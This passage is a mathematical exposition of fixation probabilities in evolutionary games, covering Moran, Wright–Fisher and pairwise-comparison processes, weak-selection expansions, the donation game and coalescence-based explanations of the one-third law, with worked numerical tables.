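In games where the gain from defecting varies, the ratios differ, but with exponential fitness we can still find their product by summing the deficits. In the common Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the nine deficits for N = 10 sum to 17. At w = 0.01, the ratio ρ_D/ρ_C is therefore exp(0.17) = 1.185. Calculating all nine products gives ρ_C = 0.0923 and ρ_D = 0.1094.

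The fixation probabilities in such games have no equally simple closed form. Traulsen and colleagues replace the sums with integrals, which gives a formula based on the error function, a standard function in statistics. The error of this approximation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N².

### Pairwise comparison gives the same result

The derivation used the Moran process only to identify γ_i with the fitness ratio. The rest also applies to pairwise comparison, because at most one learner changes strategy in each step. With the Fermi function, γ in the donation game is again exp(wΔ), so the closed forms for ρ_C, ρ_D and φ(i) are the same as in the Moran process with exponential fitness.

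Traulsen and colleagues checked the closed form against simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2 in a population of 20. This is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 added to every payoff. The added 2 cancels out of the payoff differences. They ran 10,000 simulations for each starting number they tested, and the results matched the formula closely.

Payoffs in this example are totals from 19 games, so a cooperator earns 19c + b = 21 less than a defector. At a selection intensity of 0.01, the exponent is 0.21 for one step and 4.2 for the whole population. A lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.0036, about one-fourteenth of the neutral value of 0.05. If half the population cooperates at the start, cooperators take over 11 per cent of the time.

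Other update rules give the same fixation probability if they have the same γ_i. Pires and Broom compare six rules that differ in whether birth or death comes first and whether fitness affects birth or death. In a well-mixed population, four of them have γ_i = f_D/f_C. The other two require a correction that depends on how often individuals replace themselves.

### The worked example

With N = 10, b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01, the linear fitness values are

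f_C = 0.99 + 0.01(i − 4)/3

f_D = 0.99 + 0.01i/3

Multiplying both by 300 removes the decimals and gives a simple fraction for their ratio:

γ_i = (297 + i) / (293 + i)

The first ratio is 298/294 = 1.0136 and the last is 306/302 = 1.0132. The products follow by multiplying in one new ratio at a time:

| k | γ_k, linear fitness | Product γ_1⋯γ_k, linear fitness | Product γ_1⋯γ_k, exponential fitness |
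|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0136 | 1.0136 | 1.0134 |
| 2 | 1.0136 | 1.0273 | 1.0270 |
| 3 | 1.0135 | 1.0412 | 1.0408 |
| 4 | 1.0135 | 1.0553 | 1.0548 |
| 5 | 1.0134 | 1.0694 | 1.0689 |
| 6 | 1.0134 | 1.0837 | 1.0833 |
| 7 | 1.0133 | 1.0982 | 1.0978 |
| 8 | 1.0133 | 1.1128 | 1.1126 |
| 9 | 1.0132 | 1.1275 | 1.1275 |
| Sum of products | | 9.6290 | 9.6262 |

For linear fitness, the fixation probabilities are

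ρ_C = 1/(1 + 9.6290) = 0.0941

ρ_D = 1.1275 × 0.0941 = 0.1061

Without selection, all nine products would be 1 and the denominator would be 10 instead of 10.629. Out of 10,000 populations that each start with one cooperator, about 941 would end up all cooperators, compared with 1,000 for a neutral mutant. If each started with one defector instead, about 1,061 would end up all defectors. The two fixation probabilities differ from 0.1 by almost the same amount in opposite directions, as the first-order approximation for weak selection predicts.

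For exponential fitness, wΔ = 0.01333 and NwΔ = 0.1333, so the closed forms give

ρ_C = 0.013423/0.142631 = 0.0941

ρ_D = 0.013245/0.124827 = 0.1061

The two fitness maps agree to the fourth decimal place and first differ in the fifth. Linear fitness gives 0.09408 and 0.10608, while exponential fitness gives 0.09411 and 0.10611. At a stronger selection intensity the difference is large:

| Selection intensity | ρ_C, linear | ρ_C, exponential | ρ_D, linear | ρ_D, exponential |
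|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.01 | 0.0941 | 0.0941 | 0.1061 | 0.1061 |
| w = 0.4 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 | 0.345 | 0.415 |

With linear fitness, both types have lower fixation probabilities than they would if the fitness ratio stayed constant. A defector's relative advantage shrinks as cooperators become more common, so it is largest when a lone cooperator first appears and smallest when a lone defector does.

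On a computer, it is best to store each product and multiply it by the next ratio, as in the table. Hindersin and colleagues compare this with recalculating every product from the beginning, which takes N(N − 1)/2 evaluations of the ratio instead of N − 1. For N = 10 that is 45 instead of 9, but for N = 1,000 it is 499,500 instead of 999.

### Why the number of cooperators must change by at most one

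The recursion works because each first-step equation contains only φ(i) and its two neighbours. Once we know one difference, the equation gives us the next. In the Wright–Fisher process, the next generation can contain any number of cooperators, so the first-step equation is

φ(i) = P(i,0) φ(0) + P(i,1) φ(1) + … + P(i,N) φ(N)

where P(i,j) is the probability of moving from i cooperators to j. Every equation now involves all the unknown values, and no single difference follows from the one before. Even with N = 3, the equation for one cooperator gains a term for jumping straight to three, which a Moran population cannot do.

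We can still find the fixation probabilities by solving the N − 1 equations together. Hindersin and colleagues describe how to do this with a matrix of transition probabilities. For the Moran process, only three diagonals of the matrix contain nonzero entries, so the work grows in proportion to N. For the Wright–Fisher process, almost every entry is nonzero, and solving the equations typically takes work proportional to N³. The matrix method also requires the transition probabilities themselves, whereas the recursion requires only their ratio.

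The recursion also requires that the number of cooperators alone determine the probabilities of the next step. This is always true in a well-mixed population, but on a network it may also matter which individuals cooperate. A population of 10 then has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states instead of 11. The recursion still works on a ring where offspring replace only their parent's neighbours, because the descendants of a single mutant always form one unbroken block, so their number is enough to determine the probabilities. It also works in well-mixed populations when more than two players take part in each game, because the number of players affects the fitness values but not the size of the steps.

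## Expanding the Moran formula for weak selection

The exact formula for ρ_C contains N − 1 products of fitness ratios, which makes it hard to see how much each payoff matters. A much simpler formula applies when w is small compared with 1/N. In that range, ρ_C is almost a straight line in w, starting from 1/N at w = 0. To find the slope, we keep the terms proportional to w and drop those with w² or higher powers.

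### From products to sums

Let Δ_i be the payoff deficit π_D − π_C when the population has i cooperators, which is the constant Δ in the donation game. To first order in w, both the linear and the exponential fitness map give

γ_i ≈ 1 + wΔ_i

The next step is to multiply these ratios. For the first two,

(1 + wΔ_1)(1 + wΔ_2) = 1 + w(Δ_1 + Δ_2) + w²Δ_1Δ_2

In the worked example, the last term is 0.00018, compared with 0.0267 for the term before it. Dropping all such terms turns each product into a sum:

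γ_1γ_2⋯γ_k ≈ 1 + w(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_k)

The approximation is least accurate for the longest product, which has nine factors when N = 10. It gives 1.12, while the exact value with linear fitness is 1.1275.

The denominator of ρ_C is 1 plus the N − 1 products. Each product contributes a 1, so the denominator is N plus w times a double sum, in which k runs from 1 to N − 1 and i runs from 1 to k. We can simplify the double sum by counting how often each deficit appears. For N = 4, the three products contribute

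Δ_1

Δ_1 + Δ_2

Δ_1 + Δ_2 + Δ_3

Reading down the columns, Δ_1 appears three times, Δ_2 twice and Δ_3 once. In general Δ_i appears in every product from k = i to k = N − 1, which is N − i times. Therefore

ρ_C ≈ 1 / (N + w Σ (N − i)Δ_i), with the sum running over i from 1 to N − 1.

Finally, 1/(N + x) is approximately 1/N − x/N² when x is much smaller than N. Since −Δ_i is the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's, the result is

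ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) Σ (N − i)(π_C − π_D)

To find ρ_D, we multiply ρ_C by the product of all N − 1 ratios, which is approximately 1 + w Σ Δ_i. Keeping only the terms of order w gives

ρ_D ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) Σ i(π_D − π_C)

The weight is now i, the number of cooperators, instead of N − i, the number of defectors. In both formulas, the weight is the number of residents, the individuals that the mutant type would have to replace.

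### Why rare mutants carry the most weight

For N = 10, the weights in the formula for ρ_C fall from 9 when there is one cooperator to 1 when there are nine. The weights for one, two and three cooperators add up to 24, out of a total of 45.

Selection has few chances to affect a mutant's fate at high numbers because most mutants die out before they become common. Without selection, each change in the population's composition is equally likely to add or remove a cooperator. If the population starts with one cooperator, the expected number of changes from a state with i cooperators is 2(N − i)/N. For N = 10, this is 1.8 for one cooperator, 1 for five and 0.2 for nine.

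We can recover the first-order formula from these numbers. When a composition change occurs at i, weak selection alters its average effect by −wΔ_i/2 cooperators, and in a neutral population each additional cooperator raises the chance of takeover by 1/N. Multiplying the three quantities gives

[2(N − i)/N] × [−wΔ_i/2] × [1/N] = −(w/N²)(N − i)Δ_i

which is the contribution of i to the sum. In the worked example, the population with one cooperator contributes −0.0012 and the population with nine contributes −0.00013.

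This calculation uses the neutral number of changes even though selection is present. Selection alters how often the population visits each composition, but only by an amount proportional to w. The effect of selection at each visit is also proportional to w, so multiplying the two gives a term of order w².

The weighted average number of cooperators is (N + 1)/3 in the formula for ρ_C and (2N − 1)/3 in the formula for ρ_D. In both cases, the relevant payoff comparison is in a population where roughly a third of the individuals are mutants, which also underlies the one-third law for coordination games. If the payoff difference is linear in i, as it is in every two-player game, we can evaluate it at this average instead of computing the sum. The deviation of ρ_C from 1/N is then w(N − 1)/(2N) times the payoff difference at i = (N + 1)/3, even when that number is not an integer.

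### The donation game

In the donation game, the payoff difference π_C − π_D is −Δ for every i. The weights add up to N(N − 1)/2, so

ρ_C ≈ 1/N − w(N − 1)Δ/(2N)

Substituting Δ = c + b/(N − 1) gives

ρ_C ≈ 1/N − w[c(N − 1) + b]/(2N)

ρ_D ≈ 1/N + w[c(N − 1) + b]/(2N)

With b = 3, c = 1, N = 10 and w = 0.01, the expression in square brackets is 9 + 3 = 12, and the deviation is 0.01 × 12/20 = 0.006. The cost accounts for 0.0045 of this and the benefit for 0.0015.

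| | First-order formula | Exact, linear fitness | Exact, exponential fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ_C | 0.0940 | 0.09408 | 0.09411 |
| ρ_D | 0.1060 | 0.10608 | 0.10611 |

The first-order values are slightly too low for both types. With exponential fitness, the next term in the expansion is (N − 1)(N − 2)(wΔ)²/(12N), or 0.00011 here. Because Δ is squared, this term is positive and the same for ρ_C and ρ_D, whichever type has the advantage.

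Expanding the reciprocal, the last step of the derivation, also affects the numerical result. Without it, the approximation would be ρ_C ≈ 1/10.6 = 0.0943, which is further from the exact values than 0.0940. The exact denominator with linear fitness is 10.629, so 1/10.6 is too large. Expanding the reciprocal introduces an error in the opposite direction, which partly cancels the first. Both versions have the same slope at w = 0.

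Traulsen and Hauert also give a first-order formula for a population that starts with any number i of cooperators. In the donation game it becomes

φ(i) ≈ i/N − w i(N − i)Δ/(2N)

Selection changes the fixation probability most in absolute terms when half the population cooperates at the start. With five cooperators out of ten, the chance that cooperators take over falls from 0.5 to 0.4833, a reduction of 0.0167. This is almost three times the reduction for a lone cooperator, but it is 3 per cent of the neutral value, compared with 6 per cent for the lone cooperator.

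### General two-player games

For general payoffs, the difference π_C − π_D is the straight line ui + v, so the weighted sum requires two standard results:

Σ (N − i) = N(N − 1)/2

Σ i(N − i) = N(N − 1)(N + 1)/6

Substituting them into the formula for ρ_C gives

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + w(N − 1)[(N + 1)u + 3v]/(6N)

Wu and colleagues obtain the same expression for the Fermi rule and for the Moran process with linear fitness. They also find that the second-order term in the Moran process generally depends on the payoffs themselves, whereas the first-order term depends only on payoff differences. Adding the same bonus to all four payoffs therefore leaves the first-order result unchanged, even with linear fitness.

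To write the formula in terms of R, S, T and P, we insert the definitions of u and v,

(N − 1)[(N + 1)u + 3v] = (N + 1)(R − S − T + P) + 3(NS − NP − R + P)

and collect the coefficient of each payoff:

R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) − T(N + 1) − P(2N − 4)

Separating the terms that contain N from those that do not gives αN − β, with

α = R + 2S − T − 2P

β = 2R + S + T − 4P

The fixation probability of a cooperator is therefore

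ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/6N)(αN − β)

These are the coefficients that Nowak and colleagues introduced, although they left the result in reciprocal form, Nρ ≈ 1/[1 − (αN − β)w/6].

We can check the formula at N = 2, the smallest possible population. Here αN − β reduces to 3(S − T), so ρ_C ≈ 1/2 + w(S − T)/4. The payoffs R and P drop out, as they should, because the only mixed population contains one cooperator and one defector, who earn S and T.

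For the donation game, we substitute R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0:

α = (b − c) − 2c − b = −3c

β = 2(b − c) − c + b = 3b − 3c

αN − β = −3[c(N − 1) + b]

Multiplying αN − β by w/(6N) recovers the earlier formula. The benefit b cancels out of α and remains only in β, which does not grow with N. In the worked example, α = −3, β = 6 and αN − β = −36, which again gives a deviation of −0.006.

Exchanging the two types gives the formula for ρ_D. This swaps R with P and S with T, so the coefficients become P + 2T − S − 2R and 2P + T + S − 4R.

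The sign of αN − β determines whether ρ_C is above or below 1/N under weak selection, so a simple inequality replaces a comparison involving long products. Nowak and colleagues apply this inequality to tit-for-tat against unconditional defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for n rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn R in every round. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player earns S and the defector earns T in the first round, and both earn P in each later round. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, tit-for-tat has a fixation probability above 1/N if n exceeds 10.5 in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four, 3.94 in a population of ten and 3 in a very large population.

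### When the two deviations cancel

In the donation game under weak selection, ρ_C falls below 1/N by as much as ρ_D rises above it. The formula for ρ_C weights the deficits by N − i and the formula for ρ_D weights them by i, but both sets of weights add up to N(N − 1)/2. Because the deficit is the same for every i, only the total weight matters. Since Δ is positive, ρ_C < 1/N < ρ_D, so all three tests agree.

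In other games the distribution of the weights does matter. Adding the formulas for ρ_C and ρ_D gives

ρ_C + ρ_D ≈ 2/N + w(N − 2)(S + T − R − P)/(6N)

The last term is zero if N = 2 or if R + P = S + T. The second condition is equivalent to u = 0, in which case the payoff difference does not depend on i. If S + T is larger than R + P, the two fixation probabilities add up to more than 2/N.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with N = 10 and w = 0.01, the first-order formulas give ρ_C ≈ 0.0922 and ρ_D ≈ 0.1092. These are 0.0078 below and 0.0092 above the neutral value of 1/N = 0.1. The shifts differ in size because the cooperators' payoff deficit grows with the number of cooperators, so a lone defector starts where its advantage is greatest and a lone cooperator starts where its disadvantage is smallest. The three tests still agree because the deficit is positive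 for any number of cooperators.

They can disagree when the payoff difference changes sign, as in the game from Taylor and colleagues in which each strategy is the best reply to itself. With A in the cooperator's role, its payoffs are R = 2.9, S = 1.8, T = 2.2 and P = 2. For N = 5, the payoff differences and weights are:

| Number of A players | A's average payoff minus B's | Weight for ρ_A | Weight for ρ_B |
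|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.025 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.425 | 1 | 4 |

The weighted sum for A is −0.25, which gives ρ_A ≈ 0.2 − 0.01w. For B, we reverse the signs of the differences and use the other weights, which gives a sum of −2 and ρ_B ≈ 0.2 − 0.08w. Selection opposes both replacements because each type does worse when it is rare, but it opposes B more strongly. A simple average of the four differences is positive, which shows only that ρ_A exceeds ρ_B.

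For this game α = 0.3 and β = 1.8, so A's fixation probability exceeds 1/N under weak selection in every population larger than β/α = 6. At w = 1, the value Taylor and colleagues used, it exceeds 1/N only for N from 10 to 76. The first-order formula cannot predict the upper limit because it requires w to be small compared with 1/N, and no fixed w stays that small as the population grows.

### Games with more than two players

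The derivation of the weighted sum also applies to games played in groups. Pires and Broom state the same sums for these games, with weights N − i for cooperators and i for defectors. Payoffs in group games may be nonlinear in the number of cooperators, so we need the whole sum and can't just evaluate the payoff difference at (N + 1)/3.

One example is the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group receives a reward V if at least one member volunteers, and each volunteer incurs a cost K. Individuals gather at random at many sites, and the group at each site plays the game. Volunteering is advantageous when volunteers are rare, because the reward might otherwise be lost, but not when someone else is likely to volunteer.

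In a large population with an average of one individual per site, the weighted sums give volunteers a fixation probability above 1/N if V/K exceeds 1.36, and non-volunteers a fixation probability above 1/N if V/K is below 1.89. Between these values, selection favours each type replacing the other. The thresholds differ because the formula for volunteers gives most weight to populations with few volunteers, where volunteering is worthwhile, while the formula for non-volunteers gives most weight to populations with many volunteers.

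### More than two types

With three or more types, the population no longer moves along a single line of states, so the recursion behind the exact formula does not apply. The exact calculation for three types requires solving (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 simultaneous equations, or 4,851 for N = 100. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia, 2026) avoids solving this system by treating type frequencies as continuous and expanding around the neutral solution.

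Braga and colleagues start with the neutral fixation probability, which is a type's initial frequency x_i, and add a correction proportional to the strength of selection. They derive a linear equation for this correction. If each type's fitness is a polynomial in the frequencies, the correction is also a polynomial, and its coefficients can be found by matching terms on both sides of the equation. For three types whose fitness depends linearly on the frequencies, the correction has at most nine coefficients, whatever the population size.

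The result is especially simple when each type has a constant fitness 1 + s_i:

φ_i ≈ x_i + (N x_i/2)(s_i − s̄)

where s̄ is the average of the s values in the initial population. A type's fixation probability exceeds its initial frequency exactly when its fitness is above the initial average. This means that a type can benefit from the presence of a third, less fit competitor. The formula also provides a check on the donation game, where the difference s_C − s_D is always −wΔ to first order. Setting x_C = 1/N gives a deviation of −w(N − 1)Δ/(2N), exactly as in the discrete derivation, even though Braga and colleagues assume a large population.

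When fitness depends on frequency, interactions between types can have less obvious effects. In one model, two types raise each other's fitness in the presence of a third. If they help each other equally, a type that starts below half the population is more likely to reach fixation than it would be with a partner that gave no help. A type that starts above half is less likely to, because it also strengthens its partner, which is then its main competitor.

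### Structured populations

*Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* extends the first-order expansion to any fixed population structure, including networks. Its main theorem generalises the calculation based on neutral histories. The first-order effect of selection is the sum of the expected changes that selection would cause at each step of the neutral process, weighted by reproductive value. An individual's reproductive value is its chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population under neutrality, which is 1/N for everyone in a well-mixed population.

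For the donation game, we can calculate this sum from linear equations for single individuals and pairs, because each individual's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from others. A population of 50 has 1,225 pairs but about a million billion possible states. If payoffs depend on combinations of several individuals, we need equations for larger sets, and the amount of computation grows with the size of those sets.

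On a network where everyone has d neighbours, the theorem gives an explicit formula for one common update rule. A random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy in proportion to their fitness. With average payoffs, the fixation probability of a lone cooperator is

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/2N)[b(N/d − 2) − c(N − 2)]

If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, d = N − 1 and the formula reduces to 1/N − w(N − 2)Δ/(2N). This has the same form as the Moran result, with N − 2 in place of N − 1. The effect of selection is slightly smaller because the individual that dies cannot compete for its own place. In the worked example, ρ_C is 0.0947 instead of 0.0940.

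Reducing the number of neighbours can reverse the result. With the same benefit, cost and selection intensity, but on a ring of ten individuals with two neighbours each, the expression in square brackets is 3 × 3 − 1 × 8 = 1, so ρ_C ≈ 0.1005. A cooperator is then slightly more likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant.

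## Fixation in the Wright–Fisher process and under other update rules

The exact Moran formula does not apply to the Wright–Fisher process because the number of cooperators can change by more than one in a generation. For example, if five of ten individuals cooperate and there is no selection, there is a 34 per cent chance that the number of cooperators will change by two or more in the next generation.

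A population of two is small enough for a closed formula. Let p be the probability that a draw produces a cooperator when there is one individual of each type. The next generation consists of two cooperators with probability p², two defectors with probability (1 − p)², and otherwise one of each, in which case the process starts again. The cooperator therefore takes over with probability

ρ_C = p²/[p² + (1 − p)²] = 1/[1 + (f_D/f_C)²]

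The Moran formula for N = 2 is 1/(1 + f_D/f_C). The Wright–Fisher formula squares the fitness ratio, which doubles the effect of weak selection.

For larger populations we have N − 1 simultaneous equations, and nobody has found a simple formula for their solution. Chumley and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the combination of large jumps and an expected change that varies with the population's composition. When selection is weak, we can avoid the equations.

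### Adding up the expected changes

Let X_t be the number of cooperators in generation t, starting from X_0 = 1. In the end this number is N with probability ρ_C and 0 otherwise, so its expected final value is Nρ_C. The difference between the final and initial values is the sum of all the changes along the way. Therefore

Nρ_C − 1 = Σ E(X_{t+1} − X_t), with the sum running over all generations t = 0, 1, 2, …

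This identity is exact for any selection intensity. In *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games*, Lessard (2024) applies it to populations divided into local groups, following an approach that François Rousset used in 2003.

If the population has i cooperators, the next generation has Np(i) on average, where p(i) is the cooperators' share of total fitness. The expected change is

Np(i) − i = i(N − i)(f_C − f_D) / [i f_C + (N − i) f_D]

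To first order in w, the fitness difference is −wΔ and the denominator is N, so the expected change in one generation is approximately −wΔ × i(N − i)/N.

Next we need the average of i(N − i), the number of cooperator–defector pairs. As in the Moran derivation, we can use its neutral value, because selection's effect on it only adds terms of order w². *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* proves that this step is valid for a broad class of models that includes both the Moran and the Wright–Fisher process.

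Without selection, the next number of cooperators X′ has mean i and variance i(N − i)/N. Because the mean stays the same, the expected value of X′(N − X′) is i(N − i) minus this variance:

E[X′(N − X′)] = i(N − i)(1 − 1/N)

The expected number of mixed pairs therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N each generation. It starts at N − 1, and the geometric series adds up to N(N − 1). For N = 10, b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01, the first-order contributions are:

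| Generation | Expected number of mixed pairs | Expected change in the number of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −0.0120 |
| 1 | 8.1 | −0.0108 |
| 2 | 7.29 | −0.0097 |
| 10 | 3.14 | −0.0042 |
| Sum over all generations | 90 | −0.12 |

About half of the total comes from the first seven generations. By then, the cooperator's lineage has usually died out.

Multiplying the sum N(N − 1) by −wΔ/N gives Nρ_C − 1 ≈ −wΔ(N − 1). With Δ = c + b/(N − 1), this becomes

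ρ_C ≈ 1/N − w[c(N − 1) + b]/N

The same calculation for a lone defector has the opposite sign:

ρ_D ≈ 1/N + w[c(N − 1) + b]/N

In the worked example, ρ_C ≈ 0.088 and ρ_D ≈ 0.112. Each differs from 0.1 by 0.012, twice the difference of 0.006 in the Moran process. For N = 2, the formula gives ρ_C ≈ 1/2 − wΔ/2, which agrees with the first-order expansion of the exact result.

If the population starts with i cooperators, the sum of the mixed pairs is N × i(N − i), and the probability that cooperators take over is

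φ(i) ≈ i/N − w i(N − i)Δ/N

With five cooperators out of ten, this is 0.467, compared with 0.483 in the Moran process.

### Where the factor of two comes from

We can apply the identity to the Moran process by adding up steps instead of generations. The expected change in one step is

T⁺(i) − T⁻(i) ≈ −wΔ × i(N − i)/N²

This is 1/N of the Wright–Fisher value, since a Moran step has one birth instead of N. The expected change over N steps is therefore about the same as in one Wright–Fisher generation.

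The number of mixed pairs, however, shrinks faster. Without selection, a step adds a cooperator with probability i(N − i)/N² and removes one with the same probability. The variance of the change is 2i(N − i)/N², so the expected number of mixed pairs shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2/N² per step. For N = 10, ten steps reduce it by 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in one Wright–Fisher generation. The sum over all steps is N²(N − 1)/2, and multiplying it by −wΔ/N² gives

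Nρ_C − 1 ≈ −wΔ(N − 1)/2

Selection is therefore equally strong per generation in both processes, but random drift fixes one type about twice as fast in the Moran process. This is because Moran individuals differ in how long they live as well as in how often they reproduce. Some die before they have any offspring, while others live long and reproduce repeatedly. The variance in offspring number per generation is about 2, compared with about 1 in the Wright–Fisher process.

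Under pairwise comparison with the Fermi function, the expected change and the variance per step are both half their Moran values, so the process takes twice as many steps but has the same fixation probability.

| Update rule | Expected change per step, divided by −wΔi(N − i) | Share of mixed pairs lost per step | First value divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright–Fisher | 1/N | 1/N | 1 |
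| Moran | 1/N² | 2/N² | 1/2 |
| Pairwise comparison (Fermi) | 1/(2N²) | 1/N² | 1/2 |

Multiplying the last column by −wΔ(N − 1) gives Nρ_C − 1 for each rule.

Rescaling the selection intensity makes results from the Wright–Fisher and Moran processes easier to compare. Lessard obtains the same large-population limit for both by making selection twice as strong in the Moran process, so w = 0.01 in a Wright–Fisher population corresponds to about 0.02 in a Moran population.

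### General two-player games

For general payoffs R, S, T and P, the payoff difference π_C − π_D is ui + v, and the expected change in one generation is approximately (w/N) i(N − i)(ui + v). The v term requires only the sum of i(N − i), which is N(N − 1). The u term also requires the sum of i²(N − i), which gives more weight to populations with many cooperators.

The moments of the binomial distribution give

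E[X′²(N − X′)] = [(N − 1)/N] i(N − i) + [(N − 1)(N − 2)/N²] i²(N − i)

Let M be the sum of the expected values of i²(N − i) over all generations without selection. Its first term is N − 1, because the population starts with one cooperator. Adding up the equation over all generations therefore gives

M − (N − 1) = (N − 1)² + [(N − 1)(N − 2)/N²] M

and solving for M gives

M = N³(N − 1)/(3N − 2)

Putting both sums into the identity, we get

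Nρ_C − 1 ≈ w(N − 1)[uN²/(3N − 2) + v]

and with the definitions of u and v,

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/N)[(S − P)N − R + P + (R − S − T + P)N²/(3N − 2)]

To get ρ_D, we exchange R with P and S with T. In the donation game, R − S − T + P = 0, so the earlier result follows.

As in the Moran process, the formula evaluates the payoff difference at a weighted average number of cooperators. This average is N²/(3N − 2) in the Wright–Fisher process and (N + 1)/3 in the Moran process. For N = 10, the values are 3.57 and 3.67. For large N, both are close to N/3.

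Because the averages differ, the Wright–Fisher effect is not exactly twice the Moran effect when the payoff gap varies. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, N = 10 and w = 0.01, the Wright–Fisher formula gives ρ_C ≈ 0.0844 and ρ_D ≈ 0.1184. ρ_C deviates from 0.1 by 1.99 times as much as in the Moran process, and ρ_D by 2.01 times as much.

The difference matters more for games in which the advantage changes sides. With the same payoffs, consider tit-for-tat against unconditional defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Under weak selection, tit-for-tat has a fixation probability above 1/N if the average number of rounds exceeds these values:

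| Population size | Moran | Wright–Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 7.33 |
| 10 | 3.94 | 4.03 |
| Very large | 3 | 3 |

Games must be slightly longer in the Wright–Fisher process than in the Moran process for selection to favour tit-for-tat replacing defectors, because the Wright–Fisher formula gives more weight to populations in which tit-for-tat is rare. With ten individuals and an average of four rounds per game, selection favours this replacement in the Moran process but opposes it in the Wright–Fisher process.

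### Tracing ancestry backwards

Ancestry explains both averages. If we trace the lineages of several individuals back in time, they merge whenever they reach a common parent. Population geneticists call this coalescence.

The sums above weight each population by its number of mixed pairs. This is equivalent to picking a cooperator and a defector at random from the same moment in the population's history and counting the cooperators at that moment. If q is the average share of cooperators among the other N − 2 individuals, the average count is 1 + (N − 2)q, including the chosen cooperator.

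All cooperators descend from the original mutant, so a third individual is a cooperator only if its line of descent joins the chosen cooperator's on the way back to the start. To find q, we trace three lines back to their first merger. Without selection, q is the probability that this merger joins one particular pair and leaves the third line separate.

In the Moran process only two lines can merge in a step, and each of the three pairs is equally likely, so q = 1/3 and the average is (N + 1)/3. In the Wright–Fisher process, all three individuals can also have the same parent. This happens with probability 1/N² per generation, while a particular pair merges alone with probability (N − 1)/N². Hence

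q = (N − 1)/[3(N − 1) + 1] = (N − 1)/(3N − 2)

and the average is N²/(3N − 2). Triple mergers are rare in large populations, so q approaches 1/3 and the one-third law follows for both processes.

Lessard uses the time before ancestral lines merge to explain why payoffs against defectors count twice as much as payoffs against cooperators. In a large population, three lines stay separate for about a third as long as two lines do. A sample with one cooperator and two defectors can arise either before any lines merge or after the defectors' lines merge. A sample with two cooperators and one defector can arise only after the cooperators' lines merge. Adding up the times gives the first kind of sample twice the weight of the second, so S − P counts twice as much as R − T.

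In 2007 Lessard and Ladret applied this approach to all exchangeable models, in which any reshuffling of family sizes among the parents is equally likely when selection is absent. They proved that the first-order effect of selection depends only on average coalescence times in the neutral population if a type's advantage is a polynomial in its frequency. When the advantage is constant, only the coalescence times of pairs of lines are needed. Payoffs in a two-player game vary linearly with frequency, so the calculation involves three lines, and games with more players require correspondingly more.

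For the donation game, only the probability k that two random individuals have the same parent matters. Suppose that selection changes the expected number of cooperators by −wΔi(N − i)/N per generation, as in the Wright–Fisher process. Then

ρ_C ≈ 1/N − wΔ(N − 1)/(N²k)

The probability k equals V/(N − 1), where V is the variance in offspring number without selection. In the Wright–Fisher process, V = 1 − 1/N and k = 1/N. Payoffs influence the outcome less when family sizes vary more by chance. If V were 4 in the worked example, the deviation would be 0.0027 instead of 0.012.

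### Kimura's diffusion formula

Another approach treats the frequency of cooperators, x, as a continuous quantity that drifts and fluctuates. Let m(x) be the mean change in frequency per generation and v(x) its variance. Kimura's general formula for the probability that a type with initial frequency x₀ takes over is

φ(x₀) = [∫ ψ(y) dy from 0 to x₀] / [∫ ψ(y) dy from 0 to 1]

where

ψ(y) = exp[−2 ∫ m(x)/v(x) dx from 0 to y]

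For the donation game in the Wright–Fisher process, m(x) ≈ −wΔx(1 − x) and v(x) ≈ x(1 − x)/N. The factor x(1 − x) cancels and the ratio m/v is −NwΔ at every frequency. Both integrals are then easy to solve, and with x₀ = 1/N we get

ρ_C ≈ (exp(2wΔ) − 1) / (exp(2NwΔ) − 1)

ρ_D ≈ (1 − exp(−2wΔ)) / (1 − exp(−2NwΔ))

In the worked example, 2wΔ = 0.02667 and 2NwΔ = 0.2667, which gives

ρ_C ≈ 0.02703/0.3056 = 0.0884

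ρ_D ≈ 0.02631/0.2341 = 0.1124

These values are 0.0004 above the first-order results of 0.088 and 0.112. The difference comes from the second-order term, which is positive for both types, as in the Moran process.

The diffusion formula for the donation game is the exact Moran formula for exponential fitness with wΔ replaced by 2wΔ. For N = 2 it gives 1/(1 + exp(2wΔ)), which is also the exact Wright–Fisher result for exponential fitness.

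In other games m/v varies with frequency and the integrals are harder to solve. Under weak selection, each power of the frequency contributes separately. If the payoff difference is a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, the general expansion in Lessard becomes

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + 2w[a₀/2 + a₁/6 + a₂/12 + …]

where the coefficient of x^k has weight 1/[(k + 1)(k + 2)]. This is useful for group games with nonlinear payoffs.

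The expansion assumes that the mutant starts at a very low frequency. Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2018), in *Fixation probabilities and hitting times for low levels of frequency-dependent selection*, treat any initial frequency x₀. They find that when the payoff difference is linear in the type's frequency, selection raises the fixation probability above x₀ if the type has the higher payoff at frequency (1 + x₀)/3. This threshold is about one third for a very rare type, which gives the one-third law, and one half for a type that starts at half the population.

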